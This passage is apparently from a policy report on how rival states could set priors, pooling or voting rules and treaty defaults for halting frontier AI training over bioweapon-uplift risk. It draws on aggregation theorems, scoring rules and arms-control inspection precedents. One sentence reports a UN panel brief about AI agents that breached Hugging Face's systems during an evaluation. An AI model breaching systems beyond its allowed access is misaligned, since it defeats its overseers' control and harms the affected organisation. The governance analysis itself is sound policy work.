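Both pools assume that the states are looking at the same evidence. Suppose instead that two states each start with a 5% probability that a model is dangerous, and that each then runs its own secret tests, which raise its probability to 20%. Either pool of 20% and 20% is 20%, and a rule with a 30% threshold lets training continue. But if the tests were independent, each has multiplied the odds of danger by 4.75, and together they should multiply them by 4.75 twice:

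(1/19) × 4.75 × 4.75 = 1.19

Odds of 1.19 are a probability of 54%, so the states' combined evidence calls for a halt that neither pool would order.

Dietrich and List recommend multiplying opinions in this way, after allowing for the shared starting point, when each party's evidence is private, and using the logarithmic pool when all parties have the same evidence. If both states had only read the same pilot study, the logarithmic pool's 20% would be right, and the 54% from multiplying would count the study twice. Real states would have some evidence in common and some of their own. Multiplying still works then, as long as every state has seen the shared evidence and the calculation counts it only once. Dietrich and List say that neither method is right when only some of the states share a piece of evidence, as allies might. The simplest remedy is for the states to exchange test results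 before pooling, though some results about biological weapons will be too dangerous to share.

### Voting on separate posteriors

The states could also vote instead of pooling their priors. Each would update its own prior, compare the result with the threshold, and vote to halt or continue.

Suppose five states have priors with the usual spread, centered on risk ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2. After the pooled analysis, their doubling probabilities are 3%, 5%, 8%, 13% and 18%. If a halt requires unanimity, the most skeptical state decides, and training continues because that state's probability is only 3%. If any single state can trigger a halt, the most enthusiastic one decides, and training stops because its probability is 18%. Under majority rule the median state decides, and training continues because its probability is 8%. If that state had centered its prior on 1.6, its probability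 would have been 11% and the majority would have voted to halt.

A majority vote limits the influence of extreme views. A state that gives danger a probability of zero has one vote, the same as a state that gives it 9%. But with only two states, a majority is the same as unanimity, so Washington and Beijing would need other voters or a tie-breaking rule agreed in advance.

With just the skeptic and the enthusiast, and a trial as precise as the pooled analysis, the methods compare as follows at a 10% threshold:

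| Method | Halts if the observed RR is above | Harmless models halted | Models that double success halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states must agree to halt | 1.79 | 4% | 64% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.46 | 12% | 84% |
| Linear pool of priors | 1.38 | 16% | 88% |
| Either state can trigger a halt | 1.19 | 29% | 95% |

The choice between the two pools changes the verdict in only about 4% of trials, though the real one was among them. The choice between the two voting rules matters far more. Negotiators with limited time should work out who can trigger a halt before they debate whether to use geometric averages.

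For a trial of known precision, every method in the table amounts to a cut-off on the observed risk ratio. The states could therefore bargain over the cut-off using the two columns of errors, without discussing priors. They would still need a formula for adjusting the cut-off if the trial turned out more or less precise than planned.

### When the states also want different things

So far the states have shared a threshold. In practice each would have its own, because the threshold depends on how bad a state considers a needless halt and a missed danger. If the group then pools its members' beliefs, adds up their losses and chooses the action with the lower expected total loss, it can reach a verdict that every member opposes.

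Suppose State A thinks danger unlikely but would suffer terribly from it, while State B thinks danger more likely but minds it less:

| | Probability of danger | Cost of a needless halt | Cost of a missed danger | Expected cost of halting | Expected cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3% | 5 | 95 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| State B | 18% | 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Group | 10.5% | 8 | 102 | 7.2 | 10.7 |

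Both states want to continue, but the group's figures lead to a halt. This reversal depends on A's total costs being ten times B's. If the totals were equal, the group would continue too. This is a weakness in any method that adds up costs, because no government can show another on a common scale how much it would suffer.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) argues that agreement does not support a verdict when the parties reach it for conflicting reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. Here, A and B agree to continue training, but A would halt if it believed B's estimate of 18%, and B thinks A's 3% is far too low. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

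The conflict extends beyond this example. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that a group must take its beliefs from a single member, a dictator, if it pools beliefs and values separately, keeps any belief that everyone shares, and never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for a group whose preferences must follow the same rules of rational choice as its members'. If the group must adopt every strict preference its members share, then under certain technical conditions the only solutions are dictatorial. If it must also respect cases in which some members are indifferent, no solution exists. Without the technical conditions, other solutions may exist.

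Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, avoid this problem by weakening the unanimity requirement. They describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each must be at least about 85% sure of winning. They can't both be right, and the average of the two men's values is −2 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to endorse the duel just because both men want it.

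The weaker condition requires the group to follow its members only when they agree on every probability that matters to the choice. For instance, two states would agree on the odds of a fair lottery to decide which of them hosts a trial, so if both were indifferent between two such lotteries, the group would have to be indifferent too. This condition is enough to prove that the group's beliefs must be a linear pool of its members' beliefs, and its values a linear combination of theirs.

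With linear pooling, the result again depends on whether the group combines its members' beliefs before or after they learn something new. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) changes the duel so that the second man may have a better weapon, and then both men learn that he doesn't. Under linear pooling, the group's value for the duel rises from −0.75 to −0.19. If the group had instead updated its own earlier beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the value would have risen to about 0.08 and reversed its decision. Dietrich proves that a group can stay consistent over time only by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically, given a still weaker unanimity condition and a requirement that small changes in opinion have small effects.

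Dietrich also objects that members of a group can share a belief for conflicting reasons. Two states might both put the danger at 20%, one because it trusts a worrying trial and the other because it thinks a reassuring trial was rigged. Gilboa and colleagues' condition would count that as genuine agreement.

These theorems constrain a treaty less than they seem to. A halt rule only has to determine whether training should halt, which requires a negotiated threshold but no common scale of losses. But the parties should expect that the rule will sometimes require a halt that neither wants. As sovereign states, they could then agree to ignore it. Other countries would share the danger without having a vote, so they would have good reason to object if the agreement was spurious.

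### Would more data end the disagreement?

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data will come to make the same predictions about what comes next, provided their priors meet a condition called absolute continuity. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains this condition, which in its two-sided form means that anything one person considers impossible must also be impossible for the other. The skeptical and enthusiastic priors meet it because both give some probability to every range of risk ratios, but the prior of a state that rules out dangerous uplift altogether does not.

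Published trials could also meet the requirement that everyone sees the same data. The requirement for an endless stream of data is harder to meet, because each trial takes months and developers keep replacing the models. Even so, the states' original priors could lose most of their influence after two or three rounds of trials. Suppose researchers test every new generation with the precision of the pooled analysis, and both states think a generation typically changes uplift by a factor of about 1.35 in either direction. Each trial then removes about 60% of the remaining gap between their estimates.

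A disagreement about the pace of progress lasts longer. If one state expects each generation to raise the risk ratio by a quarter, the other expects no change, and neither revises its view, their estimates for a tested model settle about 16% apart. Their estimates for the next, untested model stay about 45% apart, and a halt rule will often have to judge an untested model. The states could narrow this gap by using the trials to update their estimates of the pace.

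Another result seems to show that agreement is possible without new data. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior, and their posteriors are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

An example from Mongin's paper on unanimity shows how an opinion can carry information. Two people each privately draw a ball from an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white. Each then states the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person has also drawn one. If both say 10%, each can work out that the other ball is white, and both change their answer to 100%. Either opinion pool would have left the group at 10%.

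Exchanging posteriors could help two states that shared a prior and differed only in what they had seen. But Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, which these states lack, so it can't settle their dispute.

A deeper obstacle arises when the parties are unsure how to interpret the data. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out that people can agree on what future data will look like and still disagree about what the data mean. For example, if inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites in a country, most people will suspect a secret weapons program, but if they find it everywhere, people will start to suspect that the instruments are faulty.

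In one example, two people watch a long series of signals about which of two states is true. Each is almost sure how often the signals point to the truth, but they expect slightly different rates, and each allows a tiny chance that the signals are meaningless. When the observed rate matches what one person expected, that person becomes nearly certain of the truth. The other had thought that rate almost impossible, so they decide the signals are meaningless and return to their original prior. Both people therefore start out expecting to learn the truth themselves and expecting the other to fail. If they initially gave one of the states probabilities of one third and two thirds, their beliefs stay at least a third apart forever.

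Acemoglu and colleagues show that whether agreement survives a little doubt depends on how that doubt is distributed. In a standard class of cases, agreement survives if very surprising rates are extremely improbable, as under a normal curve, but not if their probability falls off more slowly. They also find that, when the doubt is small, beliefs come close together for long periods before they separate. This is somewhat reassuring for a treaty, whose verdict would have to come after a few trials, not infinitely many.

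Uplift trials leave much room for such doubt because they use harmless stand-in tasks. Suppose endless trials established that models raise success on those tasks by a factor of exactly 1.6. One state thinks the tasks overstate the uplift for a real weapon by a factor of 1.5, and the other thinks they understate it by the same factor. Their best estimates for a real weapon are then 1.07 and 2.4. If each state's uncertainty about its correction has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the first gives a 2% probability to a risk ratio above 2 and the second gives 73%, and more trials on the same tasks would not narrow that gap.

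The states can avoid this problem by defining dangerous uplift as a risk ratio on the stand-in tasks. More data would then bring their probabilities together, as Blackwell and Dubins proved. The states would still disagree about how success on those tasks relates to a real weapon, but they would have to settle that only once, when they chose the effect threshold a, rather than after every trial.

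## Who should set the prior when states distrust each other?

Opinion pools and votes work as intended only if each state reports what it believes. Rival states have good reasons to misreport, and nobody can check what a state believes. It is probably safest to fix the prior in the treaty, before anyone knows which model it will be applied to, and to let a joint body supply only the trial results. What happens when the parties can't agree then matters about as much as the prior.

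### Why a state would misreport

A state that leads in AI may gain by reporting skepticism, and a state that trails may gain by reporting alarm. If only the leader has a model good enough to trigger the rule, a halt gives the others time to catch up. If a halt instead freezes every developer where it stands, the leader keeps its lead and these incentives reverse. So knowing which state is ahead is not enough to tell which way a report is slanted.

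Suppose two states each report a posterior probability that the model more than doubles novices' success, and training halts if the average exceeds 10%. After the pooled analysis of the 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues, both privately put that probability at 18%. One state would lose so much from a halt that it prefers to continue. If the other reports 18%, this state can keep training going by reporting 1%, which brings the average down to 9.5%. Reporting 3% would not be enough, because the average would still be 10.5%.

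Its rival can exaggerate too. If the two reports are averaged with equal weights, any report above 20% forces a halt, whatever the other state says. In a logarithmic pool, a report of 1 in 10,000 outweighs even a rival's 99%, but the rival can then report 99.99%. Once both states exaggerate, the decision depends on the formula and on how far each is willing to exaggerate, and hardly at all on what they know about AI.

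A vote is harder to exaggerate, since each state has only one, but it doesn't show the reason behind it. When a model is either dangerous or safe, treating a missed danger as worse has the same effect on a state's verdict as raising its prior odds of danger. A state with a prior of 5% that considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a needless halt will vote the same way after every trial result as a state with a prior of 20% that considers it 4 times as bad. Other governments can't tell whether a vote to halt comes from knowledge they lack or from a greater fear of the outcome, so they don't know whether to learn anything from it.

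Leaders' speeches are no better a guide. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants a G20 deal in 2027. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

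That assessment is alarming, but it gives no probability, and it concerns human control of AI, not help for novices in a laboratory. A government could make the same speech with a prior of 3% or of 50%. Burnham is also trying to win support for a deal, which is a reason to sound urgent. That month, Trump and Xi agreed on the principle that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Their agreement is even weaker evidence of what they believe about uplift, because two leaders with very different beliefs could both accept that principle.

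### What honesty would cost

Negotiators who want to know a state's real probability have to give the state a reason to report it truthfully. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters according to how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) defines a rule as proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

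Suppose a treaty rewards each state with a quadratic score:

reward = R × (1 − (x − r)²)

Here r is the probability of danger that the state reports, x is 1 if the model proves dangerous and 0 if it doesn't, and R is the largest possible reward. Compared with an honest report, a state that believes p and reports r expects to lose R × (p − r)². For a state that believes 18% and reports 3%, the loss is

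R × (0.18 − 0.03)² = 0.0225 × R

The lie costs a state only 2.25% of the largest reward, R, so R must be more than about 44 times the gain from lying. If continuing to train is worth $10 billion to a state, the largest reward under the treaty must be more than $440 billion.

A state loses even less of the reward by telling a small lie. If its own report decides the matter, a state that believes 11% can get under a 10% threshold by reporting 9%. It would lose only 0.04% of the reward, so the reward would have to be 2,500 times the gain from lying to deter it. The rule is weakest in close cases, where a slanted report is most likely to change the verdict.

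A logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, does somewhat better. If reports had to stay between 1% and 99%, reporting 3% instead of an honest 18% would lower a state's expected score by about 4% of the range between the best and worst scores. To deter the lie, that range would have to be worth about 25 times what the state gains by lying, which is still far more than any treaty could pay.

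The payment also depends on someone finding out whether the model was dangerous. If "dangerous" means that the model would help someone carry out an attack, the parties hope never to find out. If the treaty instead defines danger as a risk ratio above 2 on harmless stand-in tasks, a later trial could settle the question, but measuring the ratio to within about 20% would take ten times the information in the pooled analysis, or roughly 1,600 participants.

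*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that make honesty worthwhile for forecasters who care about the decision as well as the score. Such a rule has to offset what the forecaster gains from each possible decision, so its designer needs a fair idea of that gain. If claiming a larger gain brings a larger payment, a state has every reason to exaggerate. Scoring is more promising for individual experts, who may personally gain little from a slanted answer, as long as their governments don't sway them with larger rewards or threats.

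### Five ways to assign the job

Since nobody can cheaply buy honest priors, the parties need an arrangement that still works when some of them lie. There are at least five candidates:

| Arrangement | Who can distort it | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty fixes the prior | Negotiators before signing, and later any state able to block an update | Before signing, there is no treaty and training continues; afterward, the old prior stays in force |
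| Each state uses its own prior and votes | Every voter | The voting rule's default applies |
| One state proposes a prior and another reviews it | The proposer by slanting it, the reviewer by refusing everything | Training halts if it needs the reviewer's approval, and otherwise continues |
| A neutral scientific panel sets the prior | Whoever appoints, employs or pressures its members | There is no prior unless the panel can decide by majority |
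| A joint body publishes only the likelihood | Whoever designs the trial, and each state through its own prior | Each state follows its own verdict |

Writing the prior into the treaty has the advantage of applying the same prior to every state's models. A state that insists on a prior skeptical of danger also makes it easier for its rival's models to pass. Slanting the prior is also riskier before the parties know which of them will have the most advanced model when the rule first matters. Governments can see who is ahead today, which limits that uncertainty, but it is still greater than it will be once a particular training run is at stake.

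The weakness is that the prior can go out of date. A prior that was sensible for mid-2025 models would soon be too low if newer ones help novices more, and the state that benefits from the old figure could refuse to change it. The nuclear test ban treaty has two procedures for changes, and it would matter greatly which one applied to the prior. According to the text published by CTBTO (2023), the organization preparing to run the treaty, a single negative vote defeats an amendment. Administrative and technical changes to parts of the protocol are easier to make. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends one and no state objects within 90 days, it passes. If a state objects, the full conference can still adopt the change, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

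An AI treaty could likewise put the formula for the prior in its main text and the numbers in a technical annex that a two-thirds majority can amend. With many parties, no single state could block changes to the prior. With only two, a two-thirds majority requires both to agree, so the treaty would need a rule that updates the prior automatically, for instance by moving its center after each joint trial.

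In the arrangement with a proposer and a reviewer, each state would propose priors for its own models and review its rival's. This resembles how the FDA and a company settle a prior, except that neither state has authority over the other. A state could reject every prior its rival proposed, though it would expect its rival to do the same. In some pay disputes, arbitrators resolve this kind of deadlock by choosing one side's final offer unchanged, which discourages extreme offers because they tend to lose. If one state proposed a prior centered on a risk ratio of 1 and the other proposed 1.6, an arbitrator whose own estimate was 1.4 would choose 1.6, the closer offer. But the two states would still have to find an arbitrator they both trusted.

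The UN already has something like a neutral panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025 with 40 experts from all regions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how the negotiators tried to keep it free of influence from governments, companies and the UN itself. Developing countries wanted a loose link that would let governments give guidance, and richer countries opposed any such channel. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at big US technology companies, and Chinese negotiators would be quick to raise this if a prior set by the panel could stop a Chinese training run.

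Independence from governments also has a drawback. Governments approve the summaries that the UN's climate panel writes for policymakers, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. But the climate panel's assessments take six to seven years. The AI panel produces annual reports and can publish shorter briefs in between, with less scientific scrutiny. The faster pace suits AI much better because models change quickly. During the eight weeks of the 153-person trial, participants gained access to two newly released models.

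The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. The central difficulty, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarizes it, is that governments want solid evidence before they regulate AI, but waiting for it could leave them no time to respond. In September, the panel published its first brief, about AI agents that breached the company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation by OpenAI. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about one as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

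This is a reasonable position for scientists, but a halt rule needs a number. The panel's mandate is to synthesize existing research, not to set a prior. The same is true of the International AI Safety Report, a separate research review led by Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. If either group set a prior that could halt training, states and companies would have a far stronger reason to influence its members. A panel would be more useful for narrower tasks, such as judging whether two trials are comparable or publishing the range of priors its members consider defensible.

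The test ban treaty offers a model for a body that publishes only the likelihood. Its International Data Centre collects signals from stations around the world that listen for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. It screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and gives a figure for how well each event meets the screening criteria. States make the final judgment about what an event was. If a state asks, the center will apply that state's own screening criteria to the same data, free of charge, and will install software the state supplies.

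An uplift body could do much the same. For the pooled analysis, it would publish the estimate on the log scale, 0.33, and its standard deviation, 0.32, along with a program into which any government could enter its own prior. No state would have to reveal its prior, and nobody at the body could slant it. Both states could use the same published facts, but the skeptical one would still get 3% and the enthusiastic one 18%. With a 10% threshold, they would reach opposite decisions, and this arrangement would not settle which one to follow.

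The treaty could specify the prior. Scientists would then run the trial, and the treaty would determine how to turn the result into a decision. This wouldn't completely separate the scientists' work from the treaty's terms, because the likelihood also depends on which outcome the analysts choose and whether they correct for known biases. The parties would have to settle these points in the treaty too, or they would end up arguing about them as scientific questions.

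### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Under the test ban treaty, a state that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can request an on-site inspection. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it; otherwise, preparations stop.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another, and the inspection goes ahead by default. The convention's council can stop it only if three quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The council has 41 members, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes.

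A hypothetical vote on halting training, held in two councils of these sizes, shows how much the default matters. Each member has a prior with the usual spread, 0.42 on the log scale, and the centers of these priors run in even steps from a risk ratio of 1 to 2. After the pooled analysis, all members vote honestly, and each votes to halt if their probability of a doubling exceeds 10%.

| | Test ban rule | Chemical weapons rule |
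|---|---|---|
| Council members | 51 | 41 |
| Members needed for a halt | 30 in favor | 11 who refuse to block it |
| Members who want a halt | 19 | 16 |
| Verdict | Continue | Halt |
| Center of the deciding member's prior | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| That member's probability of a doubling | 7% | 12% |

In both councils, a little under 40% of members want a halt, but one rule lets training continue and the other stops it. Choosing between the rules has the same effect as choosing between a single prior centered on 1.34 and one centered on 1.68. A state that lost the argument over the prior could therefore still get the outcome it wanted by winning the argument over the default, which sounds more like a procedural detail.

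The two treaties' defaults make sense given how long each inspection can last. A challenge inspection lasts up to 84 hours, while a test ban inspection can last 60 days, and the council can add 70 more. The shorter inspection is easier to trigger, which fits the earlier formula for c, because a needless inspection does less harm when it is short. Halting a frontier training run would usually do much more harm than either inspection, so the chemical weapons rule is a poor template for halts. It would work better for ordering trials. Any state could then demand an uplift trial of a rival's model unless three quarters of the council objected.

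Even a treaty with an automatically calculated verdict needs a default for when a state refuses to cooperate. If training continues without a valid trial, a state that expects a bad result will delay the trial or dispute its validity. If training halts instead, that state's rival will do the same. A better rule would count a failed trial against whichever side obstructed it, but someone would have to decide which side was responsible.

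The test ban treaty also changes its default partway through an inspection. An inspection needs 30 votes to start. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole council, 26 members, votes to stop it. A halt rule could do the reverse, with a halt starting on fairly weak evidence and lapsing after 90 days unless the council voted to extend it. A false alarm would then delay a developer by three months, and the states that wanted a longer halt would have to collect better evidence.

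Both treaties allow penalties for frivolous or abusive requests. The test ban council can consider making the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspending its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The chemical weapons council can examine whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost. Such penalties might deter false alarms without anyone having to measure beliefs, but they must not punish a state merely for being wrong. With a threshold of 10%, a halt can be justified even when the model has a 90% chance of being harmless, and many justified alarms would therefore turn out to be unnecessary.

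A low bar doesn't ensure that states will use a procedure. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. The test ban treaty's inspection vote has never been used because the treaty has never entered into force. The US and China are among the states that have signed but not ratified it.

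### Evidence that a state won't show

A state might say that its prior is high because its spies have seen something. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Koller, 2013) uses the assumption, common in economics, that everyone starts from the same prior and beliefs differ only because people have observed different things. If that were true of states, a rival's unusual prior would itself be evidence. A government that normally shared its rival's 5% prior but now reported 50% would be telling everyone that it had seen something 19 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one.

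The claim is much weaker evidence if the state might be lying. Suppose real intelligence of this kind turns up 95% of the time when a model is dangerous and 5% of the time when it is safe. Suppose also that a state with no such intelligence would claim to have it anyway half the time. Its rival would then hear the claim 97.5% of the time if the model is dangerous and 52.5% of the time if it is safe. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 1.9, and the rival's probability of danger rises from 5% to only 9%. Even if the state bluffed just 10% of the time, the rival's probability would reach only 26%.

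An honest state with alarming intelligence may therefore be unable to persuade anyone unless it reveals how it knows. The test ban treaty handles this sensibly by letting a state base an inspection request on technical information it has gathered itself, as long as it did so in line with international law. The inspection then produces evidence that every party to the treaty can see. An AI treaty could similarly let secret intelligence trigger a joint trial but exclude that intelligence from the calculation used to decide on a halt.

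Arms-control analysts already have to use priors with little data to support them. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) includes a model of an arms inspection, used to assess whether the host country is cheating. The model uses the inspecting country's prior beliefs about how the host would be most likely to cheat, and some of its probabilities had little or no earlier data to support them. The paper's method lets such probabilities vary to see which conclusions still hold. Negotiators could treat secret evidence similarly by calculating the verdict with and without it, and nobody would need to see the evidence if the verdict were the same.

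### Trials run by an interested party

The state with the most advanced model may also be the only one able to test it, and it can slant a trial without falsifying any data. It could pick tasks so easy that most people succeed without AI, which keeps the risk ratio below 2 whatever the model does. It could also run several trials and publish only the most reassuring. If each trial is as precise as the pooled analysis and the prior is flat, a 10% rule has a 10% chance of clearing a model that truly doubles success. Publishing only the most reassuring of five trials would raise that chance to 41%. A rival that ran five trials of a harmless model and published only the most alarming would have a 65% chance of getting it halted.

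The parties can prevent this by registering every trial before it starts and counting only registered trials. They also need to agree on how to assign people to work with or without the model. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, explain why randomization is so valuable when the audience is hostile. Their experimenter wants to choose the better of two policies and designs the experiment to maximize

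λ × own expected payoff + (1 − λ) × worst expected payoff

The experimenter calculates the "own" payoff with their own prior. The "worst" payoff is the lowest payoff across a set of priors that represents the audience. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and a lower λ means satisfying the audience matters more.

If λ is 1, the experimenter cares only about their own beliefs and gains nothing from randomizing. They can always do at least as well by choosing who goes into which group, for example by matching people on age and skill. But any fixed assignment leaves some people untested under each condition, and a hostile reader may hold a prior under which exactly those people matter. If the experimenter gives the audience any weight and the sample is large enough, the best design is randomized.

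The loss from a fixed assignment does not disappear as the trial grows. With a standard randomized trial of N people, by contrast, the chosen policy's expected success rate is within 1/√N of the best possible, whatever the reader's prior. That is about 8 percentage points for 153 participants and 3 for 1,140. This guarantee assumes that the participants represent the population the decision is about, which is doubtful when undergraduates stand in for would-be attackers.

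The result supports randomization between rivals but covers only part of their problem. Random assignment can't correct a bad choice of tasks, and a halt rule depends on whether a model more than doubles success, not just on which group did better. Banerjee and colleagues also leave out experimenters who want a particular result. They warn that randomization helps people with different priors agree on a procedure before the groups are drawn but not afterward, since someone who studies the actual groups may well find something wrong with them. A treaty should therefore require the parties to accept the assignment procedure in advance and bar later objections to the groups it produces.

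Researchers sometimes redraw the groups until they look well balanced. Banerjee and colleagues show that a moderate number of redraws does little harm in large trials, and they suggest a maximum of 100 or the number of participants, whichever is smaller. They also propose letting interested parties choose among the draws, which might help two states feel some control. But with K draws and N participants, their guarantee loosens to 2√(ln K / N). For 100 draws and 153 people, that is 35 percentage points. The bound is conservative, but it is still too loose to reassure a suspicious rival, so one draw would be wiser in a trial this small.

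A rival also needs proof that there was only one draw. Hong and colleagues used a public randomness beacon, a service of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that publishes random numbers at regular times. They registered in advance which times they would use, and an independent statistician ran a program that turned those numbers into group assignments. Nobody could know the numbers beforehand or secretly draw again. An outsider with the program and the list of participants can repeat the assignment to check it. Between rivals, the organizers would have to fix the list before the beacon published its numbers. Otherwise, they could rearrange the names to get the groups they wanted.

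Chinese officials might not trust a beacon that a US agency runs. Each state could instead seal a random number, and once both states had opened theirs, the organizers could add the two and keep only the last digits. The result would be random as long as at least one state chose its number at random and neither could see the other's number or change its own before the opening. A state that chose its number at random could therefore trust the draw without trusting the other state.

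Other features of the trial would need to change before a rival accepted it. The organizers registered their analysis plan after the study had begun, though before the analysts knew who was in which group. An advisory board authorized publication, and one of its members represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the makers of the tested models. The funders had no authority over the design, and such a board is a sensible precaution when results might be dangerous, but a rival government would still ask whether the board would have released a more damaging result.

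### Sealed priors and joint trials

States can seal their priors as well as their random numbers. Before the trial, each government writes down its prior, adds a long random string, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the document. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone with the document can compute, and the random string keeps it from revealing the prior. After the trial, each government releases its document and everyone checks that it matches the code. This prevents a state from changing its prior to suit the result or in response to its rival's prior.

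Sealing shows when a state stated its prior, but not whether the state believed it. A record of past priors and results might eventually expose a state that always leans the same way, but one trial provides almost no evidence of this. The skeptical prior predicts an estimate around 0 on the log scale and the enthusiastic prior one around 0.69, each with a standard deviation of 0.53, including the trial's own error. The pooled estimate of 0.33 was only about 4% more probable under the skeptical prior than under the enthusiastic one, so it gives no grounds to accuse either state of lying.

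A joint trial gives both states less reason to distrust the result. The test ban treaty's rules for inspection teams would transfer fairly well. No citizen of the requesting or the inspected state may serve on the team. States can reject individual inspectors, but only before learning that an inspection is coming. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and a refusal goes into the report. The inspected state gets 48 hours to comment on the draft, and its comments go into an annex. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations.

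For an uplift trial, scientists from third countries could judge the samples while observers from both rivals watched. Each state could choose half of the tasks from a list that both had approved. The hardest part would be access to the model, because the trial needs a version without its usual safeguards, and the developer will not want a rival's scientists near it. Participants could use the model through a remote connection, which would protect its files but leave the rival unsure that it was the same model the developer was training. The developer could publish a fingerprint of the model's files before the trial, and inspectors could later compare it with the files in the data center, but this would require the kind of physical access that states usually resist most.
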